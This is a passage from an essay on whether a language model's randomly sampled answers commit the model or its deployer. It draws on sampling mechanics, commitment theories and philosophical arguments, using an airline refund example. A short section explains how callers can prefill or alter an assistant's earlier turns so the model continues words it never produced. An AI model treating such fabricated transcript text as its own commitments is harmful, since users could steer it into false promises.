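# Whether a language model's sampled past outputs should count as its commitments

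## How a language model makes a statement, and what a commitment is

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers fit it to a very large body of writing, then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Companies use these programs as customer assistants, coding agents and advisers. People rely on the answers, quote them back, and complain when one contradicts the last, much as they would with a clerk's answers. But the program produces each answer partly by a random draw, so a customer who asks the same thing twice may get two different replies, and the program keeps no separate record of why it gave either one. Whether such a reply should count as a commitment, something that binds what the model or anyone else says and does afterwards, is a question for philosophy and law as much as for engineering.

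Suppose a customer asks the language model on an airline's website whether her ticket is refundable. Given the airline's instructions and the conversation so far, the model assigns probability 0.6 to "not refundable" and 0.4 to "refundable". The system samples "refundable" and shows her that answer, which is false.

### From context to sentence

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model's context is all the text it reads when it produces its next token: the airline's instructions, the customer's messages, any documents the airline has supplied, and the model's own earlier turns. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* likens the context to a working memory and contrasts it with the far larger body of text used in training.

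To produce a token, the model runs the whole context through a calculation with fixed parameters and arrives at a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a setting that makes the draw more or less random. The program draws one token with these probabilities, appends it to the context and repeats the calculation on the longer text until it draws a marker that ends the reply, which is called a sampled output. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) describes the process as a causal chain from token history to model state, token scores, token selection and next token. Only the selection involves chance, because the token history and the parameters determine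 the model state and the scores.

Suppose the airline's two answers first differ at the token after "Your ticket is", which can be either "not" or "refundable". At a temperature T of 1, their probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, a ratio of 1.5. Dividing the scores by T raises that ratio to the power 1/T. At T = 0.5, the ratio becomes 2.25 and the probability of "not" rises to about 0.69. At T = 2, it falls to about 0.55. As T approaches zero, the probability of the more likely token approaches 1. The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so the program takes the token with the highest score instead.

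An airline that ran its assistant at a temperature of zero would therefore give every customer with this exact context the same answer. That answer would be true, but only because the model gives it the higher probability. If the model had given "refundable" a probability of 0.6, the assistant would have misinformed every one of these customers. As Shkolnikov points out, a temperature of zero applies a fixed rule to the scores and adds no further act of choice inside the model.

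Some deployers (the companies or people that put a model into public use) can no longer choose the temperature. According to *Thinking*, a page for developers, Anthropic rejects any request to its current models that sets a temperature other than the default. Starting with the October 21, 2026 version of its API, the interface through which other software sends requests to a model, Anthropic will reject any request that sets a temperature on any model, even at the default value.

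Real answers are longer than one token, and a model could use many different sentences to tell the customer that she can have her money back. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated given the tokens before it. The 0.4 is best read as the total probability of all replies that mean "refundable". It is a probability of producing certain words, which need not equal a credence (a degree of belief) that the ticket is refundable. A model might give a wording a higher probability because it is common in the training text or suits the tone of the conversation.

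### What the model can recompute, and what is gone

After the reply ends, its text remains. DeepSeek's *Multi-round Conversation* describes the simplest arrangement, in which the server stores nothing between requests and the caller resends the entire conversation each time. Other providers can store the conversation on their own servers. They may also save intermediate results to avoid repeating calculations, but the same tokens would produce those results again. In each case, the word "refundable" reaches the next turn as part of the input, just as the customer's own words do.

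With fixed parameters, the same tokens lead to the same scores, so a model that rereads the conversation up to "Your ticket is" gets 0.6 and 0.4 again. The results can differ slightly because computers round, which makes the last digits depend on the order of addition, and hardware that serves many requests at once does not always add in the same order. Apart from that, the model could in principle work out how probable its earlier words were.

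There is some evidence that models keep track of something like this. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found an internal representation of surprise, meaning how unlikely the latest token was according to the model's own preceding prediction, and showed that it affects how spread out the next predictions are. The usual measure of surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability, which is 0.92 for "refundable" and 0.51 for "not". Even a word drawn at a probability of 0.4 is ordinary in running text, so the model need not register unusual surprise when it reads the word again.

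Rereading the text recovers the odds of each possible next word, but the random draw left no trace except the chosen word. If the draw had gone the other way, the context before it and every score would have been the same. So before the draw, nothing in the model distinguished the run that ended in "refundable" from one that would have ended in "not refundable".

Shkolnikov demonstrates this with a game. A user asks a model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and to reply only that it is done. The user keeps the temperature at zero until the final question, which asks for the number, and raises it for that answer alone. Repeated games can end in different numbers even though the model's state was identical in all of them up to the last answer, so no game had a secret number of its own. Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for the error of taking the later report as proof of an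 earlier choice.

Rereading may not recover even the odds, for several ordinary reasons. The context normally doesn't include the temperature, so rereading yields the scores but not the exact probability with which the program drew. The provider may replace the model between visits. Anthropic also notes that when a conversation gets long, chat products may drop the oldest text first, and it offers developers a service called compaction that replaces earlier turns with a summary. The customer may still have "refundable" on her screen when the model's context contains only a paraphrase of it, or nothing.

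### Reasoning that drops out of the conversation

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and readers usually see a summary of it or none of it. The model samples these tokens in the same way as any others, which shifts the random choice from the answer to the reasoning. Suppose the reasoning in one run mistakenly concludes that the fare belongs to a flexible class. When the model reaches the answer, "refundable" may then have a probability of 0.99, and the figure of 0.4 is the share of runs in which the reasoning reaches that conclusion. If the reasoning is no longer in the model's input when the customer sends her next message, rereading the visible conversation produces a different distribution from the one from which "refundable" was sampled.

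Until recently, systems usually discarded a model's reasoning after it answered. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* explains that, for o3 and o4-mini, the system discards the reasoning after each turn and keeps only the inputs and visible outputs. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* gives much the same rule to developers who run the company's downloadable model themselves, saying they should drop the reasoning once the model has given its final answer.

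The defaults have since changed at two of the large providers. OpenAI now includes whatever earlier reasoning is available for the GPT-5.6 models, but still leaves it out by default for models released before them. Anthropic keeps the reasoning from all previous turns for Opus models from 4.5 on, Sonnet models from 4.6 on, Haiku 5.5, and the Fable and Mythos models; for older models, it keeps only the reasoning from the turn in progress. DeepSeek has stayed closer to the old practice. According to its *Thinking Mode*, reasoning from earlier turns stays out of the context unless the model used a tool along the way, in which case the caller has to send it back. Google's *Thought Signatures*, which covers the Gemini 2.5 and 3 models, describes signatures, encrypted versions of the reasoning that the application should return with the conversation history. For tool use in Gemini 3, the system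 enforces this only within the current turn, so an application that loses older signatures gets no error.

Models can now sometimes access their earlier reasoning, but this can't be relied on. Reasoning does not carry over between OpenAI's model families, and a conversation that moves from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5 loses the reasoning from its earlier turns. An application also loses it when it shortens a long conversation to a summary, a method that Anthropic recommends for its simplicity. Any reasoning that does survive is more sampled text. It can contain the step about the flexible fare class, but it doesn't explain why sampling produced that step in this run.

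### Words the model did not draw

The model's side of the conversation may also contain text that the model didn't write. The caller supplies all the earlier turns, including the assistant's. Anthropic's *Create a Message* also describes prefill, which is text that the caller places at the start of the model's turn and that the model continues as if it had written it. In the example on that page, the caller asks for the Greek name of the sun, offers three options, and begins the assistant's reply with "The best answer is (", so the model only has to supply the letter.

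Prefilling is now less common because Anthropic rejects it in the final turn for Claude 4.6 and later models. An exception applies when a model breaks off with a refusal. The caller may then pass the unfinished reply to a substitute model, which continues it, so the reader gets a single answer written by two models.

A caller can also alter earlier turns. On several recent models, Anthropic checks whether anything before a block of reasoning has changed, and if so, it rejects the request or drops the reasoning. But a caller who removes the reasoning can still send an edited conversation. The airline's software could therefore give the model a transcript in which the assistant had said "refundable" when no draw had produced the word. The transcript would look the same as if a draw had produced it, although G. and Lindsey found that models can sometimes report that a response was prefilled.

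### What a commitment is

The word "commitment" has a normative and a psychological sense, and the airline case shows that they differ. In the normative sense, a commitment is the status of being answerable for what one said and bound to honour, defend or withdraw it. A traveller who signs the conditions of a fare without reading them is committed to them, whatever she was thinking at the time, and she remains committed after she has forgotten signing.

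In the psychological sense, commitment is an agent's persistence in its intentions. An agent that has set out for the station keeps going until it arrives or learns that the trains are on strike. Designers of planning software want this trait because a program that reopened every decision at every step would get nothing done. Either sense of commitment can apply without the other. A man who privately resolves to run each morning, and does so, has no obligation to anyone to run. If he promises to help a friend move house and then loses interest, he still owes the help. Shkolnikov's phrase "deferred commitment" belongs with the psychological sense, because the mistake is to infer that the model's state already contains a choice.

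An experimenter can count how often the airline's assistant repeats "refundable" when the customer asks again. Ninety-five repetitions in a hundred would show that the output is persistent, but not whether the assistant ought to repeat itself or whether anybody owes the customer a refund. Whether sampled outputs should count as commitments is a question about their normative status, so measuring persistence cannot settle it by itself.

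A normative commitment can be doxastic, which is a commitment to the truth of a claim, or practical, which is a commitment to do something. People typically undertake doxastic commitments by making assertions and practical ones by promising or planning. Philosophers disagree about what exactly an assertion demands of the speaker and who can make one. Someone who has asserted a falsehood can at least partly correct it by taking it back and saying what is true, but someone who has made a promise ordinarily can't cancel it by announcing a change of mind, because the person who received the promise has to release them.

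"Your ticket is refundable" is an assertion about the fare conditions, and if it is false, the natural response is to correct it. But when an airline says it to its own customer, it also sounds like a promise to pay. If she turned down a more expensive flexible ticket because of it, a later correction gives her accurate information but leaves her out of pocket.

### Three questions in one

The question of whether the model's statement should count as its commitment combines three separate questions, and answering one does not answer the others.

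The statement may create an obligation for the model, the airline that deployed it, or perhaps the company that built it. It may also create no obligation for anyone, just as a roll of the dice creates none.

Another question is whether the model should let the statement shape its later answers. Ten minutes later, the customer asks to cancel and get her money back. The model's earlier statement that the fare is "refundable" is still in its context. The model can stand by that statement, or it can check the fare conditions and contradict itself. Even a firm answer to the first question would not settle this one, because the airline could owe her the refund while its assistant ought to tell her plainly that the fare conditions do not provide for one.

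A customer who sees a single reply can't tell whether the model drew "refundable" with probability 0.4 or 0.99. At 0.4, about sixty of a hundred customers with the same context would read the opposite. An auditor with the transcript wants to know whether the reply reveals what the model represents as true, a choice it had made, or a reason that influenced it, and how much one sampled sentence can show about any of these.

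## The view that a public statement commits its speaker whatever lies behind it

Suppose the auditor finds that only a set of probabilities and a random draw lay behind "refundable". On one view of commitment, the statement still commits its speaker. Imagine a human clerk at the airline's desk who doesn't look up the fare conditions, but secretly tosses a coin and tells a customer that her ticket is refundable. He has no belief about the ticket either way, yet she can hold him to his answer an hour later, even if he reveals the coin toss. He is committed because he made the statement to her in a setting where people rely on such statements.

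If that is right about the clerk, a model's statements can count as commitments even though it lacks persistent beliefs, because a statement can bind its speaker regardless of what the speaker believes. Logicians, philosophers and computer scientists had worked out this idea in some detail before anyone used language models for customer service.

### Commitment stores

The philosopher Charles Hamblin came to the idea through a puzzle about bad arguments. "The ticket is refundable, therefore the ticket is refundable" is formally valid, but it begs the question, and formal logic alone can't explain what is wrong with it. The fault is that the speaker offers as a reason the same claim the listener has not yet accepted. In *Fallacies*, Hamblin (1970) therefore studied arguments as dialogues with rules, in which each participant has a commitment store, a list of statements that changes as the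 dialogue goes on. Asserting a statement adds it to the speaker's store, withdrawing it removes it, and the contents of the stores determine which moves are allowed next.

The store need not match what the participant believes. A debater who argues for a motion she privately thinks is wrong adds the same commitments to her store as a debater who believes it. The store also need not be consistent or contain everything that follows from its contents. A participant can be committed to two contradictory statements, and the other side can then object to the contradiction.

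Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe developed Hamblin's approach in *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), with particular attention to retraction. They found that whether a participant may retract a commitment, and what follows if she does, depends on the type of dialogue and the type of commitment. Someone who has asserted a claim takes on more than someone who has only conceded it for the sake of argument. A customer haggling over a price would also need different rules for retraction from one asking about fare conditions.

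### Keeping score

Robert Brandom based a theory of language on this kind of bookkeeping in *Making It Explicit* (1994). Labinaz (2018) explains in *Brandom's deontic scorekeeping model and the assertive family* that someone who makes an assertion commits herself to its truth and to whatever follows from it, whether or not she notices what follows. She also presents herself as entitled to the claim, meaning that she could justify it. Listeners grant her this entitlement by default and may repeat the claim on her authority. If someone challenges her, she has to give reasons or refer the challenger to a source. If she can't, the claim loses its authority, and nobody in the conversation may repeat it unless one of them can justify it.

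Each participant keeps their own score of everyone's commitments and entitlements. These scores can differ, and none of them is official. Two claims are incompatible when commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other, so a speaker can be committed to both but is then entitled to neither.

When the airline's assistant answers "Your ticket is refundable", the customer adds that claim to the commitments she attributes to it, along with what follows from the claim, such as that she can cancel today and get her fare back. She checks whether the claim clashes with anything the assistant told her earlier. If it doesn't, she treats the assistant as entitled to the claim. She may then tell her sister that the ticket is refundable and cite the assistant if her sister doubts it.

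Her score does not include the probability of 0.4. An engineer who knew that the same context produces the opposite answer three times in five would attribute the same commitment to the assistant but deny it the default entitlement. Randomness can therefore count against the assistant's authority without cancelling its commitment.

Suppose the customer now asks where the fare conditions provide for a refund. The assistant looks them up and finds that they don't. Because it can't justify the claim, the assistant loses its entitlement to it, and so do the customer and her sister. But the commitment stays on the score until the assistant withdraws it. If the assistant simply writes "Your ticket is not refundable", it adds a second commitment incompatible with the first, and the customer has no indication of which one stands.

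A proper withdrawal refers to the earlier statement, takes it back and gives the correct claim with its source. It should also warn the customer not to rely on what she inferred from the mistake. The assistant might write: "I told you that your ticket was refundable. That was wrong. Your fare conditions exclude refunds, so please don't cancel expecting to get your money back." The withdrawal ends the assistant's commitment to the claim, but the assistant can't truthfully deny having made it. The sister needs a correction too, and only the customer can give her one.

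The assistant never had to repeat "refundable" because it had said it before. Someone who is committed to the truth of a claim has to defend it or take it back, and the assistant can find out which to do by checking the fare conditions. So counting the statement as a commitment need not amplify the effect of random sampling. That effect would spread if the model treated its own commitment as evidence that the ticket is refundable, but there is no basis for doing so in Brandom's account.

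Brandom's scorekeeping model works less well for hedged statements. Labinaz argues that it can't distinguish the degrees of commitment expressed by phrases such as "perhaps" and "I guess", which weaken what a speaker takes on. This is a problem for an airline that wants its assistant to hedge. "I think your ticket may be refundable" clearly commits the assistant to something, but the model has no obvious way to record that commitment.

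### Public commitments between programs

Computer scientists ran into the same problem when they wanted programs from different companies to trade with one another. The existing languages for this defined messages by the sender's mental state, so a program could properly inform another only of what it believed. Munindar Singh (1999), in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, argues that such a definition cannot serve as a standard, because nobody can verify a program's beliefs without access to its construction. Even full access would not be enough, since the theories of belief then available did not yield a unique set of beliefs for a given design. He adds that communication is public. For example, a hand raised at an auction counts as a bid, whatever the person meant by it.

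His remark about full access applies fairly strongly to language models. A developer can read every parameter of the airline's model and still not know whether it believes that the ticket is refundable, or whether "believes" is the right word. The customer's claim would be delayed for a long time if it depended on settling these questions.

Singh instead gives each type of message a public meaning. When program x informs program y that p, x commits to y that p is true and that x believes p. It also commits to the group in which both operate that it has reason to know p. Singh formalises this last commitment as the claim that whenever x informs y that p, p holds. Believing p is no longer a precondition for sending the message.

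If the airline's model has no beliefs, it breaks its commitment to sincerity with every answer, including the true ones. Singh accepts that observers can't reliably check sincerity in an open system, so a designer could drop that commitment without losing anything enforceable. The commitment to having reason to know is easier to test. If the model tells some customers that a fare is refundable and others that the same fare is not, then not everything it informs people of is true. An observer can establish this from the transcripts, without a theory of what goes on inside the model.

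### Debtor, creditor, condition, content

In *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, Singh (1999) writes a commitment as C(x, y, G, p). The debtor x owes the commitment to the creditor y, and meeting the condition p discharges it. G is the group whose norms apply and which the parties can appeal to in a dispute.

Singh (2008), in *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments*, leaves G out of the formula and makes commitments conditional: if r holds, then u. He also separates practical commitments from dialectical ones, his term for doxastic commitments. The assistant's sentence could create one of each:

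C_d(assistant, customer, true, the ticket is refundable)

C_p(airline, customer, the customer cancels, the airline returns the fare)

The word "true" in the first line means the commitment is unconditional. The second line has a different debtor because the assistant has no money to return.

Whether one sentence creates both commitments depends on convention. Singh gives the example of a stock quote, which may be a claim about the price or a commitment to sell at that price. In *Commitments in multiagent systems*, he adds that a merchant's quote commits the merchant to sell, whereas traders treat a broker's quote as information only. Programs that use the languages he had in mind label each message as informing, promising and so on, but the assistant's sentence has no label. If the customer and the airline disagree about whether it was a promise, they are disagreeing about how airlines and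 their customers normally understand such sentences, which they can investigate.

Singh lists six operations on a commitment and specifies who may perform each one. The airline example on each line assumes that the sentence created a practical commitment.

| Operation | Who performs it | Effect | Airline example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create | Usually the debtor, by a statement or by taking on a role | The commitment begins | The airline, through its assistant, undertakes to refund the fare |
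| Discharge | The debtor, by making the content true | The commitment is satisfied | The airline returns the fare |
| Cancel | The debtor, within the group's policies | The debtor revokes it | The airline withdraws the undertaking |
| Release | The creditor or the group | The debtor no longer owes anything | The customer accepts a voucher instead |
| Assign | The present creditor, if authorised, or the group | Someone else becomes the creditor | Her employer, who paid for the ticket, takes over the claim |
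| Delegate | The new debtor or the group | Someone else becomes the debtor | A travel agency takes over the payment |

Whether cancelling a commitment violates it depends on when the debtor cancels. In the life cycle Singh (2019) teaches in *Service-Oriented Computing*, a commitment starts out conditional and becomes detached, or unconditional, once its condition holds. It is then satisfied if the debtor delivers and violated if the debtor never does. If neither the condition nor the content ever comes about, the commitment expires. *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* shows the same states in a diagram that also covers cancelling. A debtor who cancels while the commitment is still conditional terminates it, but cancelling a detached commitment violates it.

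When the customer comes back after ten minutes and asks to cancel her ticket, the assistant can still correct itself before processing the cancellation. The airline's commitment then ends without a breach, provided the airline's policies allow it to revoke such commitments. If the assistant corrects itself only afterwards, the airline has broken its commitment.

Singh holds that the clauses for revoking a commitment matter as much as the conditions for satisfying it. Programs that could never revoke a commitment would be too rigid to be useful, but commitments would be pointless if programs could revoke them at will. He handles this with policies, which can make one cancellation depend on another. For example, an airline could adopt a policy that it may take back a mistaken statement about refunds only if it also lets the customer switch to the flexible ticket at the price she turned down.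 Without such a policy, the formula leaves out the fact that she turned down that ticket, because her only condition is that she cancels.

### Whether a model can answer for anything

People can correct Hamblin's debater, Brandom's speaker and the clerk with the coin, think less of them or stop dealing with them. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that an entity can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing things and the agents it interacts with can sanction it in ways like these. On their account, models with no further training after learning to predict text fail the first requirement. Models trained to give correct or well-grounded answers may meet it, but they fail the second, which Butlin and Viebahn derive from assertion being a social practice governed by norms. If they are right, the assistant produces a sentence about the ticket without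 asserting it, and the customer has no doxastic commitment to enter on her score.

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, uses Brandom's own theory to argue against the view. Undertaking a commitment requires a position in a practice where others can challenge you, sanction you and make you bear the consequences of losing your entitlement. People assess a model's outputs, but the model holds no such position, and making it more capable would not give it one. A forum post, *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, makes the related point that someone who asserts a proposition in public should stake some reputation on it.

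In *Are conversational large language models speakers?*, Piwek (2024) asked two chatbots to multiply two large numbers and then challenged their answers. Gemini conceded every time, even when Piwek was clearly wrong, and ChatGPT-4o offered to recompute after each challenge. Brandom's game permits both replies, but Piwek thinks a genuine speaker cares how others assess what she says, and he saw no sign of that. The test covered only two systems from 2024 and one kind of question, so it is weak evidence about today's models. Even a model that defended its correct answers perfectly would not satisfy Fenoglio, who says that no behaviour could.

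Defenders of the public view can reply that scorekeeping already contains a sanction, the loss of entitlement. The customer can stop taking the assistant's word, and her challenge enters the context, where it affects the next answer. This sanction works within the conversation, but once she closes the window, the model that serves the next customer has no record of her distrust. A bad reputation that the model can't register warns other people but does little to hold the model to what it said. Developers can penalise false answers during training, but Butlin and Viebahn's requirement concerns the agents the system interacts with, and the customer can't retrain the model.

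Singh's work offers a better reply, because it separates the event that creates a commitment from the party that answers for it. Singh describes an eBay seller who is committed to shipping goods to a buyer and whom eBay might penalise for failing to do so. If the seller uses software to write the listings, eBay can still penalise the seller, and the software needs no stake in the outcome. Someone other than the producer of the words can therefore meet the sanction requirement. On this reply, however, the model no longer bears the commitment by itself. Butlin and Viebahn's objection thus counts against treating today's models as debtors, but it does not show that the customer has no commitment to hold anyone to. Fenoglio also leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system the position it lacks.

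Jülich (2026) argues in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* that the grounds for a machine's verdict should be open to challenge at the moment it appears. Journalists and experts answer for their claims afterwards, through corrections, liability and reputation, but a machine's verdict may reach the public with nobody clearly answerable for it. In matters of high public consequence, Jülich would let a system assert or deny a claim only with a certificate that an auditor can check, and otherwise require it to answer "Undetermined". In Brandom's terms, such a system gets no entitlement by default. An airline could apply the same rule to ticket enquiries, a much smaller matter than the political corruption case Jülich discusses, by forbidding its assistant to mention refunds without citing the relevant clause. Jülich acknowledges that a certificate supplies grounds for a claim without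 making anybody responsible for it.

### Which entity would be the debtor

The public view assigns a commitment to a speaker, but several things could count as the speaker when a language model produces the statement. Of a hundred customers with the same fare and the same context, about forty read that the fare is refundable and sixty that it is not. If the speaker is the model's weights, the fixed parameters that produce all hundred answers, then the weights are committed to a contradiction.

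Hamblin's rules allow for that, since a commitment store can be inconsistent. Under Brandom's, commitment to each claim rules out entitlement to the other, so the weights are entitled to neither, and the sixty customers who read the true answer have no better authority for it than the other forty have for the false one. Singh's logic produces no formal contradiction, because his rule against contradictory commitments applies to one debtor and one creditor at a time. That seems right for promises, since an airline can promise to refund one passenger and not another. It helps less with assertions, because the hundred answers concern the same fare conditions and forty of them are false no matter who reads them.

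The weights are a poor candidate for other reasons too. The same weights may serve a rival airline and a novelist who wants dialogue for a swindler, and any caller can add to the weights' supposed commitments by asking for a sentence or prefilling one. Different weights may also handle the customer's first and second messages.

A single conversation does better on consistency. It has one customer, and its context contains what the assistant has told her, at least until the software shortens it. The contradiction with the other ninety-nine conversations disappears, because each has its own score. A withdrawal also has to happen in the conversation to reach the person who needs it. But a conversation can't pay a refund, and it may be over before the refund falls due. A customer who opened a new chat the next day would be dealing with a different party, one that had made no statements to her.

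She would probably find that absurd. As she sees it, she has dealt twice with the airline's assistant, a persona whose name and manner stay the same from one chat to the next. A persona can survive a change of model, and people can address complaints to it. But the same persona has now given two contradictory answers. This doesn't necessarily rule out commitment, since people who contradict themselves remain committed, though we trust them less. The harder problem is that a persona owns nothing and does nothing apart from the systems that produce its words. It fits Singh's notion of a role. Roles in a group come with commitments, and whoever takes on a role acquires them, but somebody has to occupy it.

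The deployer can hold the commitment. An airline lasts longer than a chat, has money, and can owe refunds to forty customers while refusing sixty others. It can be a single debtor even though its many parts speak at different times. Singh notes that a corporation can enter into contracts as if it were an individual while consisting of several agents. Butlin and Viebahn also allow that people can use AI systems to make proxy assertions, in which the system produces the words and a human agent makes the assertion. For this to cover the airline, the airline must have authorised the assistant to speak for it. It never saw the word "refundable" before the customer did, so the authorisation would have to lie in its decision to put the assistant on its website and invite customers to ask.

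## The view that a sampled output commits the deployer and not the model

If the airline authorised its assistant's answers in this way, the answer "refundable" can bind the airline. Some philosophers, arguing mostly about what the model lacks, would say it does not bind the model. Several courts would agree, though they have mostly focused on what the company owes.

### Keshet's argument

*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) argues from four premises that language models are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility. The first is that responsibility requires commitment-bearing agency. We blame a man who deliberately deceives a friend because the deceit expresses a course of action that he has taken up and can justify or repudiate, but we don't blame someone in the same way for harm they cause during an epileptic seizure.

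The second premise is that such agency requires intrinsic intentionality and self-attributed action. Intentionality is aboutness, the way a thought is directed at something. A woman who looks into a yard and thinks "There is a dog in the yard" has a thought that means something to her, and she is mistaken if there is no dog. A thermometer that shows 22°C is about the temperature only because people read it that way, and if the figure is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned rather than made a mistake. Keshet calls this kind of intentionality derived. Self-attributed action is the capacity to take what one does as one's own. For example, someone who promises to help a friend move house can later recognise that she kept or broke her promise.

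His third premise is that this kind of agency, acting for reasons and owning the action, is the free will that matters for responsibility. The fourth is that language models have neither intrinsic intentionality nor self-attributed action. Training fits them to statistical regularities in text. He follows John Searle in holding that handling symbols by rule is not understanding, and Stevan Harnad in holding that symbols defined only through other symbols have no meaning for the system itself. Models that also process images or sound change little in his view, because they rely on text and make little use of the other inputs. He also thinks a model has no unified perspective from which it could endorse or disown its outputs. A reasoning model that generates several candidate answers and keeps the most frequent one is still selecting statistically.

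In the airline customer's case, the conclusion depends only on the second and fourth premises. If commitment requires these two capacities and the model lacks them, the assistant has no commitment about her ticket, whatever one thinks about blame or free will.

A defender of the public view would reject the second premise, since on that view a speaker takes on a commitment by making a statement in the right setting. The clerk who tosses a coin has no belief about the ticket, but he understands what he told the customer and knows that he said it, so he meets both of Keshet's requirements. The same goes for the traveller who signs the fare conditions without reading them. Examples with human speakers can't settle this disagreement, because they show only that commitment doesn't need a matching belief, not that it doesn't need a mind.

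### What changes at a temperature of zero

Sampling plays a small part in Keshet's argument, despite the title of his paper. He argues that randomness introduces indeterminacy and not authorship, although an observer might mistake the different outputs from the same prompt for choice. He includes greedy decoding, which is the same as a temperature of zero, in his list of sampling methods.

Suppose the airline sets the temperature to zero. All hundred customers with the same context now read "not refundable", which is true. On Keshet's premises, the assistant is no more committed to this answer than it was to the false one. The thermometer has no random component either, and its reading still doesn't commit it to anything. Keshet says that free will "does not depend on indeterminism per se". His argument rests on intrinsic intentionality and ownership of actions. Removing the randomness wouldn't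 give the model either of these, and adding randomness to a system that had both wouldn't obviously take either away. His point about sampling only rebuts the view that a system must have chosen its answer if it could have given another.

People also vary their wording and misspeak. A clerk who knows the fare rules explains them in different words on Monday and Tuesday, and occasionally says "refundable" when she means "non-refundable". She has to correct the slip, but nobody concludes from the variation that her statements don't commit her.

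Her slip differs from the model's draw because it departs from what she meant to say, so there is a fact about which word was wrong. The model's draw may settle the content of its answer as well as the wording. But the coin also settled the content of the other clerk's answer, and he is committed because he adopted the result and gave it to the customer as his own. Chance in the last step doesn't settle whether a model adopts its sampled words in any comparable way. That is a question about the model's capacities, which experiments on models' access to their own intentions can partly address.

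Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, reaches a similar conclusion from premises that don't mention chance, so a dispute over them would be the same at any temperature. He argues that assertion passes on knowledge through cooperation, and that a cooperative speaker must have what he calls discursive respect, a disposition to consider the listener's goal when deciding what to say and to act accordingly. Anyone who shows this respect is owed it in return. He argues that we don't owe it to language models, so they can't have it for us and therefore can't assert. A critic could reply that if a model did weigh the customer's goals, we would owe it respect.

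Almotahari takes seriously a rival position he finds in Freiman and Miller. They ask why an airport loudspeaker announcement should be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer produces the same words. He answers that the two pass on knowledge in different ways. In both cases, passengers who miss a flight because the loudspeaker gave the wrong gate will complain to the airport.

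### Whether the model has beliefs to express

In an appendix, Keshet replies to philosophers who require less for agency. One objection comes from Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which counts a system as an agent if we can usefully treat it as having beliefs and desires. Keshet answers that the stance describes how we predict the system and doesn't make the system's states meaningful to it.

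Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, no matter what it is made of. Keshet replies that matching a mind's inputs and outputs doesn't show that the system's states mean anything to it. This answers a behaviourist better than a functionalist, because the causal roles functionalists describe include what happens between input and output. A functionalist would say that a system with the right internal organisation needs nothing else to have mental states. Keshet insists that its states may still mean nothing to it, but he describes no observation that would reveal this.

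His reply to compatibilists is easier to test. They hold that a fully caused action can be free if the mechanism behind it responds to reasons. Keshet accepts this but says that models fail the condition, because they don't evaluate reasons or recognise them as reasons. Yet if the customer quotes the clause that excludes refunds and the assistant changes its answer, its behaviour has responded to a reason in at least a thin sense. Keshet would attribute the change to statistical correlation. But one could also describe a clerk's neurons without mentioning reasons, so a statistical description of the model doesn't by itself show that it fails to respond to them. He also says that a model may assert in one context that one ought to keep promises, justify breaking them in another, and be unable to reconcile the two. Showing a model both statements would help test this, but Keshet doesn't report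 doing so.

Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) makes the strongest case that language models meet the first of Keshet's two requirements. It collects five conditions that leading theories set for mental representation and argues that language models meet them all. The conditions are that a system's internal states carry information about the world, affect its behaviour, support familiar patterns of reasoning, share the structure of what they represent, and result from some process of selection.

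One of their examples is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello without describing the rules or the board. They then trained a second program, called a probe, to guess from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time. If a model can build up something like a board from lists of moves alone, then learning only from symbols is a weaker objection than Harnad's argument makes it seem.

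Goldstein and Levinstein also point out that training has a second phase after text prediction, in which people or other AI systems rate the model's responses and developers adjust the model to produce more responses like the highly rated ones. Keshet describes only the first phase and says that sampling plays no part in training. His claim that the training objective contains nothing about truth is therefore less convincing for a model whose raters preferred true answers.

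On nearly every theory, however, belief and desire involve dispositions to act as well as representations. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models have such dispositions. They think the answer depends mainly on whether a model's outputs are stable enough that the pursuit of goals best explains them, and they find the behaviour of models in games suggestive but not decisive.

This gives randomness a role it lacks in Keshet's argument. An assistant that tells forty customers one thing and sixty the opposite, on the same facts, is unlikely to have a belief about the fare. Setting the temperature to zero would make the hundred answers identical, but if a small change in the customer's wording then reversed the answer, the case for belief would be hardly any stronger. Attributing a belief to the model requires its answers to stay consistent across many phrasings of the question.

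Even if they did, Keshet could reply that Goldstein and Levinstein work mainly with theories that explain representation through physical processes. They set aside theories on which representation depends on conscious experience, because it is hard to say whether an AI system could satisfy them. Keshet's requirement that a thought be meaningful for the subject may belong with the theories they set aside. A model could also represent the fare conditions without taking its answer as its own, so the evidence weakens Keshet's claim about aboutness more than his claim about ownership.

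The deployer is responsible for a sampled output whether or not the output also commits the model. An airline is responsible for a wrong price on a sign, which has no beliefs, just as it is responsible for what its staff, who do have beliefs, tell customers.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Keshet leaves responsibility with designers, deployers, users and institutions, but doesn't divide it among them. Courts have had to decide how to divide it. The best-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a dispute over an airline refund heard by British Columbia's small claims body, the Civil Resolution Tribunal.

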